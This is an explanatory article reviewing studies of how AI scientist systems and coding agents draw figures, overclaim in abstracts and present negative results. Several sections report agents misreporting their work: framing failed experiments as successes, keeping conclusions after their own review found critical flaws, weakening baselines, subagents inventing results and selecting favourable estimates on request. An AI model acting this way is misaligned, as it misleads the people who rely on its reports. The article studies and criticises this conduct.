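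Miyai and his colleagues invented two of the three original methods, so they are well qualified to judge whether a claim about a plot holds. But three papers are a small sample, and the team does not say how many descriptions of figures were correct. They chose these papers for their quality, so the other 15 probably contain at least as many faults.

### Missing, repeated and undrawn figures

Joeran Beel and colleagues found missing and repeated figures in their independent evaluation of version 1 of The AI Scientist. At least one agent-written paper has no plots, so readers have to trust the text's description of any trend.

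The simplest cause is code that doesn't run. Suleymanli and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 drew only about 80% of the proposed charts. AI scientist systems catch most such failures because they can rerun a script. Jr. AI Scientist checks whether each plotting script has produced an image file and goes back to repair the ones that have not. But this only checks that the file exists, so a blank image or a second copy of the baseline's plot would pass.

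Some systems also remove figures. In Jr. AI Scientist, an image-reading model identifies figures that are uninformative or add little scientific value, and the system deletes them or moves them to the appendix. This reduces clutter, but a plot in which the new method and the baseline look identical may well seem uninformative, and a sceptical reader would want to see it. Miyai and colleagues don't report which figures their system removed, so it is unclear whether it has removed plots like this.

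### How version 2 of The AI Scientist inspects its plots

In version 2 of The AI Scientist, a vision-language model inspects plots while the experiments are still running. According to Yamada and colleagues, each experiment saves its scores and losses to data files in a fixed format. The system reads these files and the experiment's code, then writes a separate script to draw the plots.

If the model finds any problem in the resulting images, such as an unclear label, the system marks the whole experiment as "buggy", as it does when code crashes, and stores the criticism. When the system next chooses experiments to continue, it picks a buggy one with a preset probability and tries to repair it using the stored criticism. Otherwise it builds on an experiment with no known problems.

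Unlike version 1, the system removes an experiment with an unlabelled axis from the search until it repairs the axis. It may also remove a sound experiment because the model flagged a harmless plot.

A proper check also needs information that the image doesn't contain. A vision-language model can detect a missing legend and may notice that the bars start at 90, but it can't tell from the image that the script swapped two labels or left out a seed, because the plot still looks normal. The search's preference for good plots may even favor less honest figures, since one smooth curve looks tidier than five noisy ones. The reruns with new seeds at the end of each stage partly compensate for this.

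It is hard to tell from the available tests whether such feedback improves charts. Suleymanli and colleagues let Claude 3.7 run its code, look at the resulting chart and revise it, for up to 25 steps. It scored 8.90 out of 10 for appearance and 9.43 for handling the data, far ahead of every model that had only one attempt. One of its charts, of turnover in Dutch industry, shows smoothing properly, with a 12-month average drawn over thin lines of the raw monthly values. But the researchers did not test Claude 3.7 without the feedback, so part of the gain could come from the model being newer. They also gave o1 written advice on good chart design, without any feedback. Its score for appearance rose from 7.50 to 7.80, but its score for handling the data fell from 7.37 to 7.03.

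### How well models detect misleading charts

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether a chart was misleading for 84.1% of the real charts in Misviz, and its o3 model did so for 83.5%. About 70% of these charts are misleading, so labeling every chart misleading would be right about 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right faults for 53.6% of the misleading charts, and o3 for 58.8%.

Overall accuracy does not show the models' many false alarms. GPT-4.1 caught 94.3% of the misleading charts, and 84.5% of its warnings were correct. If 69% of the test charts were misleading, as in the whole collection, it must also have flagged about 39% of the sound charts, and o3 about 31%. Misleading charts are probably much rarer in research papers. If they made up 10% of charts there, only about one in five of GPT-4.1's warnings would be correct, and authors would soon ignore them.

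Tonglet and colleagues also generated artificial charts with Matplotlib, which resemble the plots in machine-learning papers more closely than charts from social media do. On these, GPT-4.1 scored only 67.1% and o3 68.2%, while calling every chart misleading would have scored about 61%. Of 30 GPT-4.1 mistakes the team examined on these charts, 14 came from misreading the axes and 13 from misapplying the definitions. For example, the model sometimes reported a dual axis because a chart contained several lines, as almost every training plot does.

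A much simpler program gave more accurate warnings. It checks a chart's axis data against fixed rules, such as whether the axis starts at zero and whether the ticks are evenly spaced. With the true axis data, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, but it found only 52.2% of the misleading charts because its rules cover six of the 12 kinds. An AI scientist system has the plotting script and the data, so it could run a program like this on its own figures without interpreting an image. The rule against truncated axes would need an exception for line charts.

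Newer models read ordinary charts far better than older ones, but they still judge misleading charts unreliably. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 53 questions about ordinary charts, such as which category had the highest value. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 79.9% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%, and all three beat the average person on most questions. Claude's score is probably too low because the scoring program marked some of its long answers wrong even when the conclusion was right.

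The team then showed the models 2,855 misleading charts and 285 charts it had corrected, and asked them to list any faults from a set of definitions. In the corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 faults, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, or about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 per chart. The most common false alarm across the three models was that the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. Claude did best on the misleading charts, but none of the three was consistently good. All of them did poorly at recognising cherry-picking in line charts, which is hard to spot because the image doesn't show the omitted data.

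Seto and colleagues left out charts that conceal uncertainty, partly because they found no clear consensus on when a chart should show it. They also excluded charts with missing data. Neither their test nor Misviz measures whether a model would detect missing error bars. The case for error bars is stronger for comparisons between trained networks than for charts in general, because changing the seed alone can alter the result.

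Misleading charts can also affect what an AI system does. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, as web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf. In each of 140 tasks, the agent had to look at a dashboard chart, choose an action and submit a form. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether the chart was misleading. The agents succeeded in 77.4% of cases with the clean chart and 43.2% with the misleading one.

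In 616 of the 689 cases where an agent solved the clean version but failed the misleading one, it chose the action that the chart's distortion suggested. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with the misleading charts, at 54.3%. The charts still contained enough information for the right decision, and agents sometimes caught their mistakes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first chose groundwater, then listed the values as 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, and corrected its choice before submitting.

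Dashboard tasks differ from research, but version 2 of The AI Scientist also uses its plots to decide which experiment to continue. If it misreads a plot as badly as these agents did, the error could affect the rest of the project as well as the paper. Li and colleagues found no easy remedy. A general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate of six models from 40.8% to 45.6%. In a separate test, they gave GPT-5.4 instructions for verifying the evidence in a chart. The agent then solved 20 misleading tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously solved.

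## Abstracts and conclusions that exceed the data

Writers have the most freedom in a paper's abstract and conclusion. An AI scientist system can copy a table cell from a result file, but it has to choose words like "substantial", "robust" or "because" itself, and the data may not support them even when every number and figure is right.

Many overclaims are easier to catch than wrong numbers because the claim and its evidence are in the same paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in one sample came from the wrong experiment, metric or run, which a reader needs the result files to notice.

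### What an overclaim inflates

The table groups overclaims by what they exaggerate and gives a test for each. The examples describe the hypothetical classifier from the first section, which scored 90.9% against the baseline's 90.1% on one dataset, with one run of each.

| What the claim inflates | Example | Test with the paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | "Our method substantially improves accuracy." | Find the two numbers behind the adjective, work out the difference in the original units, and compare it with the spread between runs. |
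| Scope | "Our method improves image classification." | Replace the general words with the datasets, models and settings from the results section, then reread the sentence. |
| Cause or mechanism | "Separating colour from shape raises accuracy." | Look for an experiment that changes only this part, then check whether the explanation fits every row of the results. |
| Superiority over rivals | "Our method outperforms existing classifiers." | Look up each rival in the tables and check that it had the same data, tuning and number of runs. |
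| Certainty | "The results clearly demonstrate a gain." | Find the number of runs and the interval around the gain, and see whether the interval includes zero. |

A claim fails a test if the paper doesn't contain the information needed to apply it. For example, a paper that reports no uncertainty interval and no repeated runs has no basis for using the word "clearly".

The size of a gain is easy to confuse with the certainty that it is real. With enough runs, a researcher can be nearly certain of a gain of 0.01 points, while a gain of 5 points from a single run may be luck. The baseline averaged about 90.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the new classifier averaged 90.9% over five runs with the same standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.2 to 1.5 points. That result would support "may improve accuracy slightly" but not "clearly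 improves accuracy", because the interval includes zero.

Claims of no effect can also overstate the evidence. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes software that writes systematic reviews of medical studies and scans its own drafts for 12 patterns of overclaiming. One example is "No difference in mortality was found", based on two trials with 200 patients. If half of those patients received a treatment that cut mortality from 10% to 5%, a comparison this small would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The patterns also include causal verbs in reports of observational studies, claims about outcomes that nobody measured, and claims that a treatment is better than one that was not in the comparison.

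Limiting a claim to what was tested usually makes it duller. For example, "our method improves image classification" becomes "our method scored higher in one run on one dataset". Some generalisation is legitimate, since results on a single dataset would otherwise interest few readers, but the authors should give a reason for it, such as similar gains on several very different datasets. How far a claim may go is a matter of degree, so *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for detecting overstatement in papers, grades how well a paper's evidence supports the claims in its abstract and introduction instead of sorting them into true and false.

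Such tests only compare a paper with itself, so they can't reveal reruns that the system left out or a test set that overlaps with the training data.

### A saving of one second

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried version 1 of The AI Scientist on a problem of their own, how to reduce the energy consumption of recommender systems (which predict, for example, how a person will rate a film). They supplied two ideas and starting code that trained a simple algorithm on one small dataset of film ratings. The system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, generated ten more ideas. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven each led to a manuscript.

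Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults, including missing and repeated figures and the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The evaluation does not report how many had both, so between four and seven had at least one of these problems. None gave a confidence interval or a p-value, so none could pass the test for certainty.

In one machine-generated paper, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was that training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds and predictions became slightly more accurate, although memory use also increased.

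One second out of 116 is a saving of 0.9%. If the system rounded the times to whole seconds, the true difference could be between almost zero and almost two seconds. The relevant noise is the variation in training time between runs of the same code on the same machine, where other programs may compete for the processor. Beel and colleagues criticise the manuscript for not discussing whether the difference was statistically or practically significant, but they give no figure for this variation. The table therefore uses four possible values for it, assuming that times are normally distributed and that each method ran once.

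| Standard deviation of training time | Chance that an equally fast method finishes at least one second sooner | Runs per method needed to detect a true one-second saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8% | 4 |
| 1 second | 24% | 16 |
| 2 seconds | 36% | 63 |
| 5 seconds | 44% | about 390 |

The last column gives the number of runs a standard test would need to detect the saving four times out of five. Even if training times varied by only one second, or less than 1%, an equally fast method would show the reported saving in about one comparison in four.

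A shorter training time also doesn't prove that the algorithm used less energy. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a 0.9% rise in power would cancel the saving, and the extra memory use may well have raised the power. None of the three figures measures energy. The higher accuracy isn't evidence of a saving either, because Beel and colleagues would have expected an algorithm optimised for energy to lose some accuracy, and the manuscript didn't explain why this one gained. The results support only the claim that the new version was slightly more accurate, used more memory and took about as long to train.

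Another experiment led to a false claim that a new method, e-fold cross-validation, was better than ordinary cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation tests a model by splitting the data into k parts, training k times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the scores. The new method was meant to save computation by choosing the number of parts adaptively. The system planned to test two, three, four and five parts, but its code never went beyond two. It also did not rerun ordinary cross-validation for comparison, and the new method appeared to be better.

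Beel and colleagues call that result impossible because the method can save energy but cannot, by design, improve performance. Version 1's prompt allows the system to reuse an old baseline score, which is reasonable if only the algorithm changes. Here the system changed how performance was measured, so the old score was no longer a fair comparison. A reader could have suspected a problem without seeing the code, either by knowing what the method can do or by looking for a baseline run under the same conditions.

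All seven manuscripts relied on a single dataset. Beel and colleagues attribute this to their starting code, which included only that dataset, and think the system would probably have used more if given them. Their evaluation covers one topic and a language model from May 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems.

### Explanations that contradict the agent's own data

The dual-scale paper from version 1 of The AI Scientist gave an explanation that its experiments did not test. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied a worse case, in which agents defended explanations that their own results contradicted.

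In a particle physics task, coding agents had to find out whether photon arrival times at one detector in ice can distinguish muons from electrons. Both emit light when they cross ice at very high speed, but a muon leaves a long straight track, whereas an electron sets off a compact shower of secondary particles. The agents simulated particles passing between 10 and 25 metres from the detector, chose a statistic that separated muons from electrons, and wrote a report.

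Eulig examined 28 attempts, 20 by Claude Opus 4.6 and eight by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In four of the 20 and three of the eight, the statistic worked in the conditions that the agent presented as evidence, but the explanation contradicted the agent's data or went beyond it. The clearest example is from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent argued that the shower spreads out the electrons' light, so that electron events last longer than muon events at every distance. It had measured the following spreads:

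| Distance from the detector | Spread of arrival times, muons | Spread of arrival times, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 4.73 nanoseconds | 5.68 nanoseconds |
| 20 metres | 10.25 nanoseconds | 9.10 nanoseconds |
| 25 metres | 8.84 nanoseconds | 6.61 nanoseconds |

The rule holds at 10 metres but fails at the other two distances. Checking the explanation against each row of the table would have revealed this.

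One Claude agent made a similar mistake after correcting a false statement in its prompt, that electrons produce the larger share of early light. All five agents given this prompt rejected the statement because their data showed the opposite. This agent then chose the spread of arrival times as its preferred statistic and wrote that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. At 10 metres its own figure for muons was 6.73 nanoseconds, hardly more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the share of early light because the direction of the difference was supposedly inconsistent, although muons had the larger share at all three distances in its table.

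A paper can be cautious about the scope of its findings and still explain them incorrectly. Three Claude agents, working without hints, measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and by 25 metres it was 0.51 for both. The agents reported that the difference faded with distance, but wrongly attributed it to a sharper burst of early light from the electron's compact shower. At 10 metres, the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first was 0.37 for muons and only 0.17 for electrons.

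The agents' statistic gave the opposite answer because electron events contained about eight times as many photons. With so many photons, a few arrive very late and lengthen the event, so most of the others fall into its first quarter. None of the three agents computed the share of photons arriving within a fixed time, so a reader could have found the error only with the raw data and some knowledge of the physics.

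Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by working out what it predicts for a setting the agent did not use to justify it, then comparing that prediction with data from the setting. If a paper reports results for several settings, a reader can do this without further data. The check flags four of the seven faulty attempts. The other three, which relied on relative time windows, need a second check, a recalculation with a statistic already known to be sound. Such a statistic is seldom available for a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the attempts, so catching all seven does not show how well they would work on new cases, and an explanation that passes may still be wrong.

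In one borderline case, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent drew too strong a conclusion from a single noisy run. It found that muon events had the wider spread at 10 and 20 metres but not at 25. It reported the reversal and attributed it to scattered light, but still called the spread "a robust indicator". In Eulig's pooled data from many runs, muons do have the wider spread at 25 metres, so the reversal was probably noise. But at 10 metres the two spreads are about equal, and the difference changed sign in 10 of 25 single runs. The agent simulated only 50 events for each particle type at each distance, too few to show that the spread was a robust indicator.

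Another prompt required agents to write a section headed "What could be wrong" before their conclusions. None of the five Claude agents given this prompt defended a false explanation, compared with three of the five given no hints. However, three of the five prompted agents only counted photons, which separates the particles without any claim about timing, so they had less to get wrong. Both Gemini attempts with this prompt contained a false explanation.

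This is evidence that the fault exists in several models, but weak evidence of how common it is. The test used one simulation, with five attempts per prompt for Claude and one for each Gemini model, and Eulig alone classified the reports. The classification also depends on judgement. The abstract on the conference page for *Position* counts four of the eight Gemini attempts as having the fault. The full paper counts three and puts a fourth in a separate class because both its result and its explanation failed.

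### The same estimates with a different conclusion

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents get from results to a conclusion. They asked Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had worked on the same question with the same survey data.

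In each run, the agent had to finish a written plan before it analysed any data. It then wrote and ran the code, produced a table of estimates, and chose one of three verdicts: support for the hypothesis, lack of support, or not testable. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. The neutral prompt set out the task. The biased prompt added that the agent was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

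The biased prompt changed little. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief and practically zero in either case. Runs with a verdict of support rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, changes that could easily be chance with 20 runs.

With the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code's estimates again moved little, but its verdicts reversed.

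| Agent | Prompt | Estimates significantly below zero | Runs with a verdict of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

An auditor who looked only at Claude Code's estimates would conclude that the confirmatory prompt hardly mattered. Checking each number against the code would not reveal the overclaim either, because the numbers could all be correct. The agent overclaimed when it turned dozens of mixed estimates into one verdict. A neutral run of Claude Code produced about 53 estimates on average, so about ten of them would have been significantly negative. Those ten are enough to fill a persuasive paragraph, even though the large majority of estimates show no clear effect.

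Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, for instance significantly negative effects in at least four of the six policy areas. Claude Code's plans contained such a rule in 11 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and 8 of 20 with the confirmatory prompt. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. At least ten of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule concluded that there was support.

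Missing rules can't fully explain this, though. Of the 18 confirmatory runs that ended in support, at most 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule also ended in support. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Alizadeh and colleagues found that three confirmatory runs had loosened their criteria. In one, the agent accepted p = 0.10, and in another it switched to a more lenient count after acknowledging that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary. A written rule therefore seems to help only if somebody checks that the conclusion follows it.

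The confirmatory prompt asked Claude Code for favourable results, and the agent supplied them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a user can steer a conclusion than of how often an agent overclaims unprompted. With the neutral prompt, the agents declared support about as rarely as the human teams, eight of 72 of which did so. But a person who reads only the conclusion doesn't see the prompt, and the verdict is worded the same whether the agent weighed all its estimates or picked a few.

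The result for verdicts is also narrow, because it comes from one research question and only one of the two agents changed its verdicts much. The paper describes the confirmatory prompt inconsistently, in one place as the instruction to select supportive results and in another as an instruction to audit an earlier null result. Nobody gave the human teams a comparable instruction, so there is no way to tell whether people would have resisted it better. Even without such an instruction, people's conclusions differ from their estimates. In the earlier project, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

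*Inference after coding agents* (2026), a later study, gives a more favourable picture of Claude in at least one setting. After looking at about 30 results for one dataset, Claude wrote that it "did not lead with the most statistically compelling result", because doing so would overstate the evidence. This caution was justified because, if there were no effect and the 30 tests were independent, at least one would give p < 0.05 about 79% of the time. Claude also reported how many results it had looked at, which readers need to know to judge the one it led with.

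The study found that such selective behaviour depends on the model and the context. How the agents measured employment and whether they controlled for the chain each observation came from accounted for most of the differences in significance between their analyses. The agents seem to have made these choices partly because they considered them sensible, not purely to reach significance. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of one group of analyses methodologically sound. Analyses can meet that standard and still end in an overclaim if the verdict doesn't match the estimates, as in the immigration experiment.

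## Negative results presented as successes

An experiment that runs properly and finds no effect has produced a null result and should be reported that way. If the experiment breaks down, for instance because a network never learned its task, the question is still open, and the paper should acknowledge this. AI agents have presented both outcomes as successes, often without any false numbers, and have also reported breakdowns as null results.

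Many of the examples come from AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs in which agents took a scientific question from the first idea to a finished report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the failures in each run using an agent judge, a language model that inspects the report, code and logs.

### How a failure becomes a success in print

An agent can make a failure look like a success by changing the metric. In one run, an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two programs that find objects in images. Their scores can range from 0 to 1, and a usable detector needs well over 0.5. The standard detector scored 0.015 and the new one 0.150, so neither works. In its report, the agent claimed a "9.8× improvement" and tried to preempt the objection that both scores were too low by calling the relative comparison the robust finding. The ratio is correct,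 but it is large only because the first score is close to zero. The same rise of 0.134 from a starting score of 0.5 would be an improvement of 27%.

A change of metric does not always hide a failure. Fei and colleagues fault another agent for studying how digital adoption differs between small firms of different sizes, when the published study behind the task had measured prediction error. But the agents never saw the published outcome, and a second agent with the same task also left out prediction error, so the task description may well explain both omissions.

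Some agents state the failure accurately, but only late in the report. An agent on GLM-5.2 generated its own dataset to test whether a model gains from relating text to a second kind of data. In the report's review section, it conceded that the dataset may not have allowed any model to gain much this way. The experiment could not answer the question, but the agent's final conclusion was still that "the strong version of the open question is refuted".

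Papers can also describe a null result as "promising". This is a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run, so nothing in the paper can contradict it. An agent on GPT-5 mini put a number on such a prediction when it studied whether pruning, which removes some of a network's connections, reduces a small network's energy use. Its results file gives 1,191.4 picojoules for the network both before and after it lost half its connections. Its report gives only about 596 for the pruned network, with a brief note that this assumes a processor that skips the missing connections.

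Agents can also present a malfunction as a discovery. Another DeepSeek agent rebuilt tauFisher, a method that estimates the time of day from gene activity, and tested it on artificial data. The rebuilt program answered "about 11.5 hours" for every sample. A constant answer falls within two hours of the true time in 4 of 24 cases, or 16.7%, which is exactly the accuracy the agent measured. The most likely explanation is a bug, but the agent concluded that the original method exploits special features of real biological data.

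Finally, an agent can report that it finished the work instead of what it found. "We implemented the method and evaluated it on five datasets" is true whatever the evaluation showed. One agent on Qwen 3.7 Max stopped after about 65 seconds, said it had completed the ideation stage and asked for its next instruction, although it had not written any experiment code. A GLM-5.2 agent handed in a report whose self-review fields contained only the words "To be filled in Stage F", and a program that checks whether those fields exist would count the review as done.

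### A forecast that beat a broken baseline

One task in AutoResearchEval concerned forecasting the energy buildings need for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The question was whether a lightweight, interpretable model that runs on small devices could beat a deep neural network.

The agent began carefully. It downloaded real energy data, split them strictly in time order so that no model trained on future data, and set the input scaling from the training period alone. As a baseline, it trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences. It compared this baseline with two generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input so that a person can see what each one contributes.

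The slimmer GAM's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's, but the LSTM's R², a measure of how well a forecast fits, was only 0.076.

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A model that always predicts the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The LSTM's score therefore meant that its squared errors were only 7.6% smaller than those from always predicting the mean. The agent noted that scores above 0.6 are typical. The LSTM had learned almost nothing, so outperforming it showed only that the LSTM was broken.

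An LSTM that trained normally would probably have beaten the GAM, unless this dataset is unusually hard to predict. As a rough check, the errors can be scaled so that the constant guess has an error of 1. If the GAM's 22.4% improvement over the LSTM refers to root-mean-square error, the LSTM's R² of 0.076 gives an error of √(1 − 0.076), or 0.96. The GAM's error is 0.776 times that, or 0.75, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.44. An LSTM with an R² of 0.6 would have an error of √0.4, or 0.63, about 15% lower than the GAM's. If the 22.4% refers to squared error, the GAM's R² is only about 0.28, and that LSTM's advantage would be larger.

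The agent found the fault itself, writing in the review section of its report that the baseline was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or, as its own review suggested, added a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Fei and colleagues estimate that either would have taken one line of code. A persistence forecast could not have repaired the comparison with the LSTM, but it would have shown whether the GAM was any use.

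The abstract opened with the claim that the GAM's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's. That figure is correct, so checking it against the logs would not have revealed the problem. The agent disclosed the flaw in the review section, but people who read only the abstract will see a claim that the agent had already withdrawn.

In a different load-forecasting run, an agent on MiniMax M3 weakened its LSTM baseline by withholding past load values, which it gave to its own model, a set of decision trees. The agent's analysis had found that the load one hour earlier was the strongest predictor. The trees had an average error of 5.95% and the LSTM 48.79%, and the agent concluded that deep sequence models were unnecessary.

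### Known flaws in 660 of 800 runs

The judge found that in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent, like the one that beat the broken LSTM, wrote down a critical flaw during its self-review and still reported the unrevised conclusion. This was the most common of the 45 kinds of failure in the study.

This count includes negative conclusions, such as the one about combining text with other data, so it is not a count of failures presented as successes. A severe flaw can also leave part of a claim standing. Human authors publish papers with known limitations too. The difference is one of degree, because an ordinary limitation narrows a claim, whereas one that makes the results "uninterpretable" cancels it.

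The figure also depends on the judge. In a test on 50 runs, human experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge recorded. If that rate held here, they would agree with about 560 of the 660 cases. But Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual kinds of failure, and they treat this group as less certain. Deciding whether an agent recognised a flaw and ignored it takes more judgement than spotting a contradiction between a report and a file.

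### Does the scientific literature teach this habit?

One proposed cause is that journals publish far more successes than failures, so a language model may have seen few papers in training that report a failure plainly. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results. Among 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome, the share was 44%. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles on machine learning for equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

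Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, calls this distortion the null result gap and defines it as a difference between two shares:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. Only about 36% of 100 studies held up in a large replication project, so the gap is 0.56. Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. All three estimates are rough.

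Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist system widens the gap in three steps. Its literature search finds more positive papers than negative ones, its writing turns mixed evidence into a confident story, and its automated reviewer favors fluent and novel claims. Chauhan assigns these steps factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to the paper's main figure, a 2.18-fold amplification.

Nobody has measured this amplification in a working system. Chauhan calls the factors "first-order estimates, not direct measurements" and bases them loosely on studies of other things, such as how often language models overgeneralise when they summarise research. Lower settings give an amplification of 1.52 or 1.33 times, which Chauhan takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But every factor is at least 1 by definition, so the product can never show a reduction. Multiplying the psychology gap by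 2.18 gives 1.22, and since the difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, Chauhan treats the result as an index.

Even an exact figure for the bias in the literature would not be enough to predict how a system reports its own results, because a system could read biased papers and still report its failures honestly. The forecasting agent may have learned from the literature to open an abstract with a positive result, but it could recognize an unsound baseline, since its review explained what was wrong with its own.

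Lee hypothesizes that models inherit this bias and proposes a test. Researchers would give language models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask how likely each trial was to succeed, and compare the answers with the outcomes. This would show whether models overestimate the chance of success. To find out whether the same bias affects how models write about their own null results, researchers would have to train models on different texts and compare the papers they write.

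### A review without consequences

Fei and colleagues offer a different explanation. Each agent reviews its own draft and can submit the report unchanged whatever the review finds. They suggest a system could refuse a report until the agent changes the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

They also conclude that the models cause the failures, not the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop), because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. Their design can't support that conclusion. Six models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI, so no model ran in more than one harness. All eight combinations also followed the same six-stage procedure, which ended with the agent reviewing its own report, and that procedure could have caused the failures they share.

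Fei and colleagues also cannot rule out that some agents skipped repairs because they ran short of time or text, both of which were limited in every run. This is less plausible for the forecasting run, where a persistence forecast would have needed almost no time or text.

### Agents that gave up their marketable claims

The best evidence that agents don't generally hide failures is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked people who had written those papers to grade the results like conference submissions. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments.

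One question the agent studied was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. It planned to make its main claim that traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but dropped this when an early test found no effect. It also compared its method with a rival that steers the model's internal activity. Its method had no advantage when both had equal training budgets, and the agent gave up its main claim at that point. Near the end, it spent nine hours testing a new method, which clearly failed, and recorded that result too.

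The other question was how to detect, without labels, that a model for tables has become less accurate on new data. The agent discarded its initial ideas one after another and decided to write a paper about a negative result. Later, a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse that result. The agent checked the statistics and corrected an error that would have made the paper more attractive.

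Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no case in which an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. To their surprise, they found the opposite tendency. Before the experiment, seven of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or otherwise select results. The logs did contain five instances in which a subagent, a helper that the main agent delegates work to, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, so none reached a finished paper.

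The agent had instructions to double-check its helpers. This fits the view that agents act on errors when required to, but every run included the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer made the remark about "post hoc choices" quoted earlier. He meant choices such as which personality traits to study, and he suspected them after reading only the paper. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for a narrower problem, a paper that gets a high score for an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early was similar to gaming the task.

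The second reviewer, Viet Nguyen, praised the table paper's honesty and its thorough account of limitations, but gave it the lower score. The agent had tried six ways of using the model's internal signals, rejected all of them within 14 hours and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In the final self-review, a subagent that saw only the finished PDF had already objected that six failed attempts do not establish that none can work. The flaw that Fei and colleagues describe therefore also occurs in this paper, which overclaims a negative result.

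The paper also made a positive claim, that a simple test based on the model's confidence beats two published detectors. The agent wrote its own version of one of them, D3M, although the original code was public. According to the self-review, beating this version is weaker evidence than beating the released one. The comparison used artificial changes to the data. On real changes, the test's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper did not compare it with the two detectors on those.

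Across many rounds, the self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but did not fix the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, so a shortage of money does not explain why the experiments went unfixed. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both agents cited the most lenient outside AI reviewer in their final reports, although the other reviews were much harsher.

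Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

### The accepted workshop paper

The workshop paper from version 2 of The AI Scientist is another honest negative result. It ranked in the top 45% of the 43 submissions, but the workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asks for negative results and accepts about 70% of papers. Yamada and colleagues chose manuscripts partly by how well the idea fitted the workshop's theme, so their selection favoured a negative result as much as the prompt did.

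A negative result can be reported honestly and still be unsupported. This paper's test set overlapped with its training set, so any improvement on new examples could show only in the part that did not overlap. The experiment was therefore a poor test of the method, though the method may well be useless.

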